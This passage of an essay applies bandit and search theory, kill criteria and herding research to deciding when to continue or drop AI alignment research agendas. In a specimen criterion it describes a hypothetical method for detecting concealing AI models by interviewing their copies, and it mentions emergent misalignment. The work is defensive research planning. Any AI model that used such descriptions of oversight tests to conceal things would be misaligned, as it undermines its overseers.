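For the new machine, let δ be 0.9, so that $1 per pull forever is worth $10. The gambler has a 30% chance of getting that $10. She has a 70% chance of getting nothing on the first pull and then switching to the guaranteed payment, which is worth 9g from the second pull on. The equation is 3 + 6.3g = 10g, so g is about 0.81. The new machine's next pull is worth only 30 cents on average, but the value of exploring adds about 51 cents, so she should prefer it to any guaranteed payment below 81 cents per pull.

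Scully and Terenin prove that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal under certain conditions. Playing one machine must reveal nothing about the others, and a machine must not change while nobody plays it. The gambler must know the odds, such as the 30% here, even though she doesn't know which kind of machine she has. Payments must lose value over time, or the game must eventually end. She must play one machine at a time and be able to switch for free. If all this holds, she can work out each machine's index without considering the others.

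### Weitzman's rule for costly options

The economist Martin Weitzman studied a related problem, in which people pay to find out what each option offers and can finally use only one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, pictured the options as closed boxes. A box costs c to open and contains an unknown reward x. Its reservation price, z, is how good a reward the searcher would already need to have for opening the box to be just barely worth the cost. If there is no delay, z solves

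c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The cost equals the average amount by which the new reward would improve on z, counting a worse reward as zero improvement. The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when her best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box. Scully and Terenin show that a box's reservation price is its Gittins index.

Weitzman's example is a research department with two possible ways to make a product more cheaply. The alpha technology costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. With an interest rate of 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper, quicker and less risky.

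The department should nevertheless start with omega. The best plan that does so is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. Allowing for the delays, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56. The department can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still try it if omega fails. Weitzman concluded that unlikely options with high payoffs should be among the first that people investigate.

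This advice depends on having time to try something else afterwards. If the department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. Similarly, if a researcher expects to have time for only one more agenda before powerful AI arrives, Weitzman's result gives her no reason to prefer the long shot.

Weitzman's rule is simpler if every box contains either the same prize R or nothing. A box that costs c to open and has probability p of containing the prize then has a reservation price of R − c/p, so the searcher should open the box with the highest ratio of p to c. For agendas that aim at the same goal, with c measured in years of work, this means choosing the one with the highest chance of success per year. That chance can change as the work goes on.

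### How many barren years to accept

Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being sound, meaning that its central idea can work. If it is sound, it yields a breakthrough in any given year with probability 25%. If it is unsound, it never will. The chance that it is sound and still has n barren years in a row is 0.3 × 0.75ⁿ, and the chance that it is unsound is 0.7. After n barren years, the probability that it is sound is therefore

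0.3 × 0.75ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.75ⁿ + 0.7)

Multiplying this by 25% gives the chance of a breakthrough in the next year.

| Barren years so far | Chance the agenda is sound | Chance of a breakthrough next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 15% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 12% | 3.0% |

If the best alternative offers a 4% chance of the same breakthrough each year, the researchers should switch to it after three years without success. Over ten years, this plan gives them about a 38% chance of success, compared with 34% if they work only on the alternative and 28% if they stay with the agenda throughout. As in Weitzman's example, they do better by starting with an option that would be the worse choice if they could never leave it.

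The answer depends heavily on both the initial estimate and the alternative. The next table gives the number of years without results after which the researchers should switch. A zero means they should never start the agenda.

| Initial chance that the agenda is sound | Alternative offers 2% a year | 4% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 9 | 6 | 3 |

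Researchers can therefore be right to drop an agenda that nobody has refuted. After three barren years, the agenda in the example still has a 15% chance of being sound, half of what it had at the start. The rule will lead researchers to abandon many good agendas, since 42% of sound ones would have three barren years in a row (0.75³). Researchers would still lose more by waiting, because they cannot tell these agendas from unsound ones.

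Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar judgement about sparse autoencoders. It decided that its time was better spent on other work without needing to know whether the autoencoders' flaws were fixable.

Researchers can also have good reason to keep an agenda that is doing badly. If the alternative has only a 2% chance of success each year, they should continue even after five years without success, when the chance that the agenda is sound has fallen to 9%. A critic who wants them to stop has to name a better alternative, and more evidence that the agenda is doing badly may not be enough.

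### When one breakthrough leads to others

So far we have assumed that the search ends with the first breakthrough, so researchers gain nothing from learning that the agenda is sound. They only need to compare each agenda's chance of a breakthrough next year. Exploring is worth much more if a sound agenda keeps yielding breakthroughs after the first. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004) analyse this case in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. Their risky option yields rewards repeatedly at random times if it is good and yields none if it is bad, and people can always switch to a safe option.

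Let s be the safe option's yearly yield, g the yearly yield of a good risky option, λ the rate at which its breakthroughs arrive and r the discount rate. Someone who looked only at the immediate payoff would stop when the chance that the risky option is good fell below s/g. Someone who also took the future into account would continue until it reached

p* = μs / ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs), where μ = r/λ

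With the numbers above and a discount rate of 5%, s/g is 16% and p* is about 3%. The researchers should then accept ten years without results instead of three.

A deadline reduces this advantage because researchers would have less time to benefit from what they learn. With no discounting, they should give up after six years without results if the work had to end after ten years, and after four if it had to end after five. This effect is separate from the one discussed earlier, in which a deadline leaves too little time to complete several steps in order.

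For an alignment agenda, the right number depends on what a breakthrough would be like. A single method that solved the whole problem would resemble the one-prize case. A better understanding of neural networks might lead to many useful methods, which is a reason to explore for longer if there is time to develop those methods.

### What a barren year shows

The example assumes that a sound agenda has a 25% chance of a breakthrough each year. Supporters of theoretical work often reply, as MIRI did, that breakthroughs are much rarer. Suppose the chance were 10%. After three years without a breakthrough, the agenda would still have a 24% chance of being sound, compared with 15% in the original example. But its chance of producing a breakthrough in the next year would be only 2.4%, down from 3% at the start. If an alternative offered 4%, the researchers should never have begun. So if breakthroughs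 are rarer, a few years without one are weaker evidence that the idea is unsound, but the case for working on it is also weaker, unless a breakthrough would be worth more than one from the alternative.

A better defence is that the early years are preparation. Suppose researchers need two years to build tools before any breakthrough is possible, and the original numbers apply after that. Two years without a breakthrough would then be no evidence against the agenda. Looking only one year ahead would be a mistake, because then nobody would ever start.

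Scully and Terenin give a version of the index for tasks of unknown length that avoids this mistake. It divides the expected time spent by the chance of success, using the stopping time that makes this ratio lowest. Before any preparation, the agenda would take about 27 years of work per breakthrough, so the alternative, at 25, is slightly better. After one year of preparation the agenda's figure falls to 22 years, and after two it falls to 13. Someone starting today should therefore choose the alternative, but someone who has already built the tools should stay with the agenda for three more years. Her past effort matters only because it has shortened the work that remains.

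Researchers also have to agree on what counts as a year without progress. For sparse autoencoders, that would depend on whether they measured reconstruction error or usefulness on real tasks. A year in which researchers made no progress because they lacked the computing power to try their ideas is much weaker evidence against an agenda than a year of failed experiments.

### Options that change while nobody works on them

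The proof that the Gittins index is optimal assumes that an option does not change while no one is working on it. This assumption fails for alignment agendas, so choosing between them is what mathematicians call a restless bandit problem. Debate, for example, became easier to test because other people built better language models. Suppose researchers dropped the agenda in the example after three years without a breakthrough, and new tools then raised a sound agenda's yearly chance of a breakthrough from 25% to 40%. The dropped agenda's chance of a breakthrough in the next year would rise from 3.8% to 6.1%. If the alternative still offered a 4% chance, researchers should return to the agenda, even though they would have learned nothing new about whether the idea was sound.

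An agenda can also get worse while nobody works on it, because people forget how the code works or take other jobs. The comparison of yearly chances leaves out this loss.

Work on one agenda can also change the estimates for others. If experiments showed that human judges cannot reliably settle even the small claims at the end of a debate, this would count against other methods that depend on human judgement. Weitzman's rule does not account for this. Weitzman thought it plausible that people should favour an option whose result would help them evaluate others, but found this hard to turn into a simple rule.

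### Switching costs

Unlike a gambler changing machines, researchers may need years to become good at something else. Suppose the researchers in the example have had three unproductive years and would need two years of retraining before they could work on the alternative. If the deadline is seven years away, they should still switch, because they would have about an 18% chance of success, compared with 13% if they stayed. If it is four years away, they should stay, because they would have a 10% chance, compared with 8% if they switched. A newcomer who would need two years of training for either agenda should choose the alternative in both cases. Experienced researchers can therefore be right to stay in an agenda that newcomers should not join.

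In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that scientists' work tends to have less impact the further it is from their earlier research. The pattern holds across fields, career stages and kinds of funding. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but suggested other explanations for the pattern, such as changes in what journals want to publish. Work in a new subject may also take longer to be recognised.

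Lost expertise is probably not the only cause. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a similar penalty in admissions to doctoral programmes, before applicants have built much expertise or a reputation. Applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptionally influential work. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, so part of the penalty for switching may come from how others judge newcomers.

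These studies are about academic research in general. Moving from one agenda to another in machine learning may be much easier than changing discipline, since many of the same skills apply. A move from agent foundations to experiments on language models could be closer to a change of discipline. If funders pay for retraining, researchers can more easily switch when there is evidence that their agenda is no longer the best choice.

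### Leaving the exploring to others

If one group spends a year on an uncertain agenda and publishes its results, the other groups also learn whether the agenda is promising, without spending a year on it themselves. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) points out that information is therefore a public good, so each group has a reason to free-ride by letting others do the exploring.

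Keller and colleagues model several groups that choose between the same safe option and the same kind of risky one, and can see one another's results. Near the point where the groups together ought to stop experimenting, the information from one more experiment is worth more to all of them combined than the safe payoff given up to run it. But the group that runs the experiment gives up that whole payoff and gets only its own share of the benefit, so it prefers to stop earlier.

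With the numbers used above, ten cooperating groups would keep exploring until the chance that the agenda was sound fell to about 0.4%. If no breakthrough came, they would do about 19 group-years of work in total (a group-year is one group's work for a year). If each group instead pursued its own interest and all behaved alike, they would stop when the chance fell to 3%, after about ten group-years. A single group on its own would do the same amount, so without a breakthrough, adding nine groups would not add any exploration, even though the field would have much more to gain from a breakthrough.

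In other models, sharing results can encourage exploration. Bolton and Harris find that a group may explore more now to get others to explore sooner, because it will benefit from their results too. This doesn't happen in Keller and colleagues' model, where the first breakthrough settles whether the option is good, leaving others nothing to add. Alignment results are rarely so conclusive, so a promising early paper could well attract others whose work then helps the first group. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, finds that shared knowledge can also encourage exploration by speeding up later innovations.

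The result also depends on how groups respond to one another. In Keller and colleagues' model, each group bases its choices only on how likely the option currently seems to be good. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, 2019) shows that efficient exploration is possible in some of these games if groups can also respond to what others did in the past. For example, groups might agree to share the work and stop cooperating with any group that did not do its share.

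Alignment researchers have other reasons to explore. The first person to make a discovery usually gets most of the credit, and many people care about making AI safe whether or not the success is theirs. Someone who values a breakthrough equally no matter who makes it has no reason to leave the exploring to others. But a researcher who needs publications for her next job may reasonably prefer an agenda with dependable results and wait for someone else to test the uncertain one. Her choice can be right for her even if it leaves the field with too little exploration.

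### When nobody knows the probabilities

One objection is that nobody knows the chance that an agenda like agent foundations is sound, or how often a sound agenda would yield a breakthrough. An exact formula doesn't make the result reliable if its inputs are guesses. In the table above, when the alternative offers a 4% chance a year, raising the initial estimate from 30% to 50% doubles the acceptable number of years without a breakthrough from three to six.

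These rules can still be useful when the odds are somewhat uncertain. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices still give the best choice for many ways of learning about the odds during a search. This helps only if people have some idea of the odds to begin with. Weitzman admitted that many of his assumptions were unrealistic and suggested using his rankings as a "rough planning guide".

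The calculation can still be useful in reverse, to find what someone would have to believe for their decision to make sense. Suppose a supporter accepts the 25% yearly chance of success for a sound agenda and the 4% chance for the alternative, but wants to continue after five years without success. In the one-prize case, this is reasonable only if she initially thought the agenda had at least a 45% chance of being sound. To continue after ten such years, she would need to have started at about 77%. If she would not have been that confident at the start, she should stop or explain which other number she disputes.

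Comparing an agenda with its alternatives can also show the source of a disagreement. Two people may agree completely about the agenda but disagree about whether to leave it after three years without results, because one thinks the alternative has a 4% chance of success each year and the other thinks it has a 2% chance. More experiments within the agenda will do little to settle their argument, but a few months of testing the alternative might.

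Some conclusions hold across a wide range of estimates. If the alternative offers 4% a year, an agenda with a 10% chance of being sound is not worth starting, and neither is one with any other chance below 16%. When small differences between estimates change the decision, the options are usually close in value, so choosing the wrong one loses little. This does not hold when the estimates could be wrong by a large factor, as they may be for the more speculative agendas.

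The people who provide the estimates often care about the result. A supporter who wants three more years can later raise her initial estimate from 30% to 50%, and nobody can prove that she did not start with the higher one. Recording the estimates before the work begins would make this harder.

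## Stopping rules and kill criteria set in advance

Supporters who record their estimates before the work begins can also record what they will do if the results disappoint. A stopping rule is any rule for when to stop putting effort into an agenda. A kill criterion is a stopping rule, written in advance, that commits people to stop if they have not reached a specific observable state by a specific date.

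### A state and a date

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, recommends kill criteria to anyone starting something uncertain. Drake writes in *5 Tips to Help You Know When It's Time to Quit* that these often take the form of a promise to quit if one has, or has not, reached a particular state by a given date. Wharton's *It's Not You—It's Your Goals* (2023) gives the example of a company that will stop developing a product if it hasn't met certain benchmarks within two months. Another of Duke's examples, in Coaching for Leaders' *How to Quit Bad Stuff Faster, with Annie Duke*, is that Everest climbers agree on a time to turn back before they set out, because exhausted people who can see the summit are badly placed to judge whether they can still get down safely.

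A stopping rule needs both a criterion, such as beating a baseline, and a date. Without a date, a team can always say that its method hasn't beaten the baseline yet. If the team sets only a date, it can wait until then to decide what counts as good enough.

Kill criteria are easy to confuse with other ways of planning research. A team working on debate, for example, might hope that human judges will reach 85% accuracy on some kind of question by the end of 2027. The table shows four ways the team could plan around that hope.

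| Rule | What the team and its funder fix in advance | What happens at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 85% accuracy by the end of 2027 | The team reports whether it got there |
| Time-box | The date only | The team looks for a result it can test, and ends the work if it has none |
| Stage gate | The date and the questions the funder will ask | The funder weighs the answers and decides whether to pay for the next stage |
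| Kill criterion | 85% accuracy by the end of 2027, or the work stops | Someone checks the figure, and the team stops if it is below 85% |

At a stage gate, a funder with a target of 85% could decide that 84% and rising is good enough. A kill criterion deliberately removes this flexibility. It doesn't oblige a team that reaches 85% to continue, so the team may still leave for something better. Wharton also advises scheduling regular reviews of a goal's costs and benefits, because both can change after the goal is set.

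### Why decide before the results arrive

The argument for setting kill criteria in advance is that people judge their own failing projects badly. A perfectly rational researcher would not need such criteria, because she could wait until the decision was due, consider everything she had learned and choose better than she could have in advance. In principle, as Staw (1981) explains, only future benefits and costs should affect whether to continue. But people also want to make up for past losses and to seem rational, and one way to do both is to commit more resources to the same course of action. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

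The classic experiment is Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions should get an extra $10 million, while others read that someone else had chosen. All then learned how the divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups, including students who had inherited an equally bad choice, gave the chosen division averages of about $8 million to $9.5 million.

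Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used the same story with 365 Polish-speaking participants, about 50% more than Staw had. The participants gave more money to whichever division was doing well. Having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect on how much they gave (p = 0.83) or on how they reacted to bad news (p = 0.70). However, the researchers deliberately left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice, and this could matter if people escalate to justify themselves.

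The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this failure and one mixed result. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's findings. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics. Its participants reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves.

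Responsibility for a decision is therefore not always enough to make people escalate. Alignment researchers who have spent five years on an agenda meet both of Martens and Orzen's conditions, if lost years count as a loss. But they know far more about their work than a student knows about an imaginary company, so some of what looks like escalation may be good judgement.

Spending more after bad news can also turn out well. Sleesman (2012), in a review of research on escalation, mentions that US government support for the insurer AIG grew from $85 billion to $172 billion as new problems appeared. Government auditors were very unsure that AIG could repay it, but the government later recovered its money with a profit. A kill criterion set at $85 billion would have prevented the later payments, whether or not they were wise.

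Stopping may also harm a researcher's reputation. In three experiments with 3,888 people in total, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (*Staying the Course*, 2021) found that observers placed more trust in people who escalated their commitment than in those who did not, and entrusted them with 29% more money. A researcher who leaves a failing agenda may therefore seem unreliable to colleagues and donors, even if leaving is right. If she announced the stopping criterion in advance, she keeps her word by stopping when it is met.

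In three experiments, two of them based on poker, people who planned in advance to think carefully at a critical point were less likely to stick to a failing course (Doerflinger 2017). This supports choosing in advance when to decide whether to continue. It is weaker evidence for fixing the decision itself in advance, because the participants remained free to continue.

Giving the decision to someone else may help too. Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker make the later decision. Giving the decision to the whole team is less promising, since Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984), in *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, found that groups escalate too. In an experiment by McCain (1986), 100 business students escalated at first and then cut back, and they escalated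 less when other investments were available. A team that writes a kill criterion should therefore also write down what it would do instead.

How long a research leader persists with an agenda may also depend partly on whether her last mistake was continuing a failing project or abandoning a promising one. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that these two mistakes had different effects on how managers handled the next project.

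### Trying the riskiest part first

A kill criterion is most useful if it can be met early, before the team has spent most of its time and money. Astro Teller, who runs Google's innovation lab X, gives the example of someone who wants to earn money from a monkey that juggles flaming torches on a pedestal. That person should train the monkey first, because anyone can build a pedestal, but it is worthless if the monkey cannot learn to juggle. According to Coaching for Leaders, Annie Duke adds that people who find the training too difficult tend to go back to building pedestals instead of giving up.

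For sparse autoencoders, the hard part was finding the concepts that matter for safety. Researchers could keep improving at the easier task of lowering reconstruction error without learning whether an autoencoder would find deception. Google DeepMind's team now thinks it made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster if it had measured its progress on proxy tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of that year.

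The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a more precise version of this advice that accounts for how long each part will take. Suppose a project has two parts and fails if either part fails. Building a dataset would take six months and has a 90% chance of working. Testing whether a model represents the relevant concept at all would take one month and has a 50% chance. If the researchers build the dataset first, the project will take 6.9 months on average (6 + 0.9 × 1). If they start with the test, it will take four months on average (1 + 0.5 × 6), because half the time they won't need the dataset. The project has a 45% chance of success in either order.

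In general, if researchers learn only at the end of each part whether it has worked, they save the most time by starting with the part that has the highest value of

(1 − p) / T

where p is the part's chance of success and T is how long it takes. The hardest part does not always come first. An easy part that takes one month and has a 90% chance of success scores 0.1, while a hard one that takes eight months and has a 40% chance scores 0.075. Doing the easy part first takes 8.2 months on average, compared with 8.4 for the other order.

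If a failure can show up at any time during the work, the answer changes and the hard part should come first. Steinhardt then compares the parts by the rate −ln(p)/T, which is about 0.105 per month for the easy part and 0.115 for the hard one. The difference is small in both cases, and nobody knows such probabilities accurately enough to rely on it.

Researchers can often save more time by quickly checking whether a part of the project is likely to work before they do it properly. Before building the full dataset, they could read a few hundred examples to see whether it would contain what they need. Steinhardt recommends doing this for every part before completing any of them. A team could then set its first kill criterion for a few weeks after the start, when it would lose little work by stopping.

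### Two weeks, then a test

Google DeepMind's interpretability team sets time limits on exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity and cannot predict what they will find. They choose a setting that resembles future AI systems in important ways, explore it freely for a fixed time, and then look for a proxy task to check what they have learned. If an idea shows no "signs of life" after about two weeks, the team abandons it. The team also advises researchers to step back every few days and ask whether they have found anything interesting.

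The proxy task can be one that researchers think of only at the end of a project. In one project, researchers compared models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. They noticed that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. The ordinary model could also correct itself reasonably well if someone supplied the "Wait", so the researchers guessed that reasoning training had mainly taught the model when to do this. To test the guess, they let the ordinary model write the answer and used the reasoning model only to trigger the corrections. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

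If researchers reach the end of the period without a proxy task, the team recommends that they stop or try something else. They can extend the period once, by a fixed length of time. Like Duke, who recommends a "quitting coach", the team suggests discussing the decision with someone outside the project. Researchers who go through several rounds without finding anything should consider switching to projects that start from a proxy task.

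The team exempts Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic because its good judgement and early access to new models make it likely to find something interesting. The team doubts that many other researchers have either advantage. The exception could be a loophole, since most people think their own judgement is good, though early access to a new model is easier to check.

How strict the rule is isn't entirely clear. The team answers the objection that the rule sacrifices breakthroughs by saying that people can treat it as a check-in after two weeks and deliberately choose to continue if they have ideas or see progress. The team also accepts longer periods for research in which each experiment takes longer, such as designing new kinds of network. Researchers may spend two weeks on each of several successive approaches to the same difficult problem, so the rule need not end work on that problem.

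The advice comes from the team's experience, and nobody has compared similar groups working with and without the rule. Following it risks little, because stopping by mistake usually loses only a few weeks of work that someone could later repeat.

### Strict gates and tolerance for early failure

Evidence about larger decisions comes from other fields, such as drug development. After a period of poor results, AstraZeneca set stricter criteria for advancing its drug projects. Teams had to show that they had identified the right biological target and the right patients, that the drug reached the right tissue and was safe enough, and that it had commercial potential. *Impact of a Five-Dimensional Framework on R&D Productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reports that the success rate from choosing a drug candidate to completing phase III trials rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

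This is a large improvement, but a success rate can rise even when fewer projects succeed. For example, a company might have 100 drug candidates, four of which would succeed. If its gates stop 90, including two of those four, its success rate rises from 4% to 20% but it produces half as many new drugs. The change could still be worthwhile if the company uses the savings well. AstraZeneca also reorganised its research in other ways during these years, and there was no similar company without the gates to compare it with.

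*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) points in the other direction. It studied biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that supports people for renewable five-year terms, reviews the first term leniently and reduces funding gradually if it does not renew. The paper compared them with scientists who had won early-career prizes but depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which were usually shorter and tied to particular projects. It estimated that the institute's support increased the number of papers by about 39% and nearly doubled the number in the most-cited 1%. The institute's scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect of people who take more risks.

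The institute chose its investigators, so they might have done better anyway, although the study adjusted for differences in their earlier records. It also gave them prestige and more generous funding, so tolerance for failure may explain only part of the difference. Neither study measured anything like progress towards a safety method by a deadline. A highly cited paper can be useless for making AI safe, and a drug company knows much better than an alignment researcher what a successful product must do.

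The two results are compatible. AstraZeneca could use existing tests to answer the questions at its gates, and a failure late in clinical trials is extremely expensive. The institute funded people whose best ideas nobody could have described at the start, but it still reviewed them after five years. For an alignment agenda, this suggests applying strict criteria once researchers know which result they need, but not in the early years if they are still looking for the right question. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, it could come before a five-year first term ends.

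### Easy targets and moved dates

A team that loses its funding if it misses a target has a reason to choose an easy one. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda has a 30% chance of being sound, and the team proposes a target it would have a 95% chance of reaching if the agenda were sound and a 90% chance if not. Reaching the target would raise the funder's estimate only to 31%. If those chances were 70% and 10%, success would raise the estimate to 75% and failure would lower it to about 13%.

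The funder can ask the team and a sceptic to write down both probabilities before agreeing to a target. If the sceptic also expects the team to reach it, the target is too easy. However, the harder target would end 30% of sound agendas. A team will accept that risk more readily if failure does not also end its members' careers, so a funder who wants honest targets should offer members time to move to other work. Wharton advises leaders not to reward people only for reaching the finish line.

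A team can also rewrite a criterion after missing it. A change may be justified, for example if a new model makes the planned test meaningless. A reasonable compromise is to allow changes only until the final test begins, and to require a written explanation for each. Publishing the criterion makes later changes visible, and a judge from outside the team has less reason to excuse a failure. The judge doesn't need to know the agenda as well as the team does if the only question is whether the team met the criterion.

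Having a stopping date often matters more than the exact date chosen. In the earlier example of an agenda with a 30% chance of being sound, researchers did best to switch to the alternative after three years without results. Switching after any other number of years from one to six would lower their chance of success over ten years by at most about two percentage points, whereas never switching would lower it by about ten. Critics may still say that any date is arbitrary, and when the date arrives, someone will certainly raise Feyerabend's question of why not wait a little longer. The team can reply that it chose the date before it knew the result.

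### From projects to agendas

The strongest reason for doubt is that kill criteria suit projects better than agendas, because people learn when to quit through practice. Expert poker players fold about 80% of their Texas Hold'em hands, according to Wharton, while amateurs play more than half of theirs. The experts have had thousands of hands to learn from. A researcher could complete 20 short projects in a year and notice that she gives up too early, but she may work on only three or four agendas in her career.

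A failed test is also weaker evidence against an agenda than against a project. Steinhardt warns that an experiment usually tries only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea. He thinks that when one fails, researchers should ask why, and whether every other version would fail for the same reason. A kill criterion for an agenda should therefore concern something all its versions need, such as a step in its theory of change. If no such step can be tested yet, meeting the criterion can justify ending a particular method or grant without counting the agenda as failed.

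Sparse autoencoders show why a kill criterion should be narrow. Google DeepMind's team could have promised in January 2024 to stop working on them if a probe built on their latents did not beat a dense probe on new kinds of prompt by the end of June. The test needed little computing power, and the team might have reached its eventual conclusion months earlier. But abandoning autoencoders for all purposes could also have prevented their later use in discovering unexpected things about models. A better criterion would have ended only the work on detecting known concepts.

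Debate is a harder case. Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, and a funder could reasonably have asked for debate rules that avoided it by the end of 2023. No one found such rules until 2025, and those work only for stable arguments. If everyone had followed the criterion and never reconsidered, the theoretical work would have stopped too early. The criterion would have done much less harm with a condition for reopening the work, such as a proposal in which the honest debater no longer has to find the error in the opponent's argument.

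OpenAI's Superalignment team had a public goal and a four-year deadline, but the deadline was a milestone rather than a stopping rule. OpenAI did not say what would happen if the team missed it, or what test would show whether the team had succeeded. It disbanded the team three years before the deadline, so the goal was never used to test the team's ideas.

MIRI's 2017 research directions had no deadline for judging whether they had failed. When Soares reported "steady progress" in 2019, a criterion might have required MIRI to give a working demonstration of one capability built on the new foundations by the end of that year, to a judge bound by confidentiality. MIRI could then have told donors whether it had passed while keeping its research private.

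### A specimen criterion

The parts fit together best in a complete example. Imagine an agenda called copy interviewing. Its central idea is that overseers can catch a lying AI system by questioning several copies of it separately, as detectives question suspects. A liar has to invent details, and the copies may invent different ones. The riskiest part is that identical copies might invent the same details, so the researchers first spend two weeks interviewing copies of a model that they have told to lie. The copies contradict one another often enough to justify continuing. In January 2027 the team and its funder publish the following agreement:

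- Claim: when a model is concealing something, overseers can detect this from contradictions between its copies, even if the team has never seen that kind of concealment.
- Observable: an outside group prepares 200 models and trains 100 of them to conceal something. The team's method must catch at least 15 more of these than the baseline, in which a second model reads one copy's answers and judges whether it is lying. Each method may wrongly accuse at most five of the 100 honest models.
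- Date: 30 June 2028.
- Judge: the outside group keeps secret which models are concealing something, scores both methods and publishes the results. The funder pays it separately, whatever the outcome.
- Consequence: if the team misses the target, it stops work on the agenda within three months. The funder then pays its members for six months while they retrain or look for other work.
- Extension: if the method catches between 8 and 14 more models than the baseline, the team may have six more months and one more test, on 200 new models. The target stays at 15, and there is no second extension.
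- Shelving: two members spend a month publishing the code, the interviews, the versions that failed and their best explanation of why.
- Reopening: the funder will consider a new proposal if someone finds a way to make copies invent details independently, or if the baseline catches fewer than 30 of 100 concealing models in a newer generation. A named person checks once a year whether either has happened.

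The target of 15 allows for luck. Suppose the baseline catches half of the concealing models and chance affects the two methods' scores independently. A useless new method, meaning one no better than the baseline, then has about a 2% chance of passing the first test. A good one that can catch 70% of such models has about a 79% chance. The extension raises the good method's overall chance of passing to about 93% but barely changes the useless one's, because few useless methods score close enough to the target to qualify for a second test. If the funder initially thought the new method had a 30% chance of being good and a 70% chance of being useless, a final failure would lower the chance that it is good to about 3%.

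A method that can catch 60% of the concealing models would pass only about 36% of the time, even with the extension. If the funder would be happy with ten extra catches in 100, it should lower the target and pay for a larger test. The funder and the team need to settle the target before January 2027, because after a near miss the team will have a strong incentive to say that ten extra catches were enough.

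Passing would justify paying for a harder test with a new criterion, but it would not show that copy interviewing works on models that have learned to deceive without anyone training them to. If the test failed, the stopping rule would apply only to this team and this grant, and another group could still continue at its own expense.

Shelving means stopping work on an agenda while recording its state and what would justify resuming it. The funder pays for a month of writing, which is little compared with the years of work it preserves. The most valuable part of the record is the explanation of why the agenda failed. For example, if the copies had produced the same invented story, a later team would need a new way to make them differ. If the outside group's models had been too easy for the baseline, a later team could restart with the same method once harder models were available.

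## Herding into agendas and out of them

Researchers herd into an agenda when they choose it because others did, even though their own evidence doesn't justify the choice. They can also herd out of an agenda, leaving it because others left. If the copy-interviewing team stopped work, for example, some other researchers might drop the idea without having tested it.

### Crowds that are not herds

Many people may join an agenda because they have seen the same good evidence. In early 2025 researchers reported emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour misbehaves much more widely. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 17 outputs on this from that year and estimates that 10–50 full-time staff work on it. The basic experiment is cheap to repeat, so people could join because of results they had seen for themselves.

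Researchers may also choose to work on the same agenda because the work goes better when others are doing it too. After Google DeepMind published a large collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, other groups could study the same autoencoders and compare their results directly.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what each researcher would have chosen without seeing anyone else's choice. Researchers who had good evidence of their own would have chosen the same agenda. Those who were coordinating might have chosen a different one, but they can explain how their research benefits from others working on the same agenda. Herders would also have chosen differently, and their research gets no such benefit.

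Herding can be sensible for an individual, since the people she copies may know something she doesn't. But it leaves those who come later worse off, because they learn nothing new from her choice.

### How a line of people can go wrong

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. What everyone knows beforehand slightly favours A. Ninety-nine people also have private information that B is better, but the one whose private information favours A chooses first. That choice cancels out the second person's private information, so she also goes to A, and everyone else follows. In the same year Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the same process and called it an informational cascade.

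Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to join a new agenda, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time. Each sees what earlier researchers chose but not their evidence, and tosses a coin if undecided.

The first person follows her own evidence. The second does the same if his evidence agrees with her choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If the agenda is good, the chance that both join is

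0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

If it is bad, the chance that both join is

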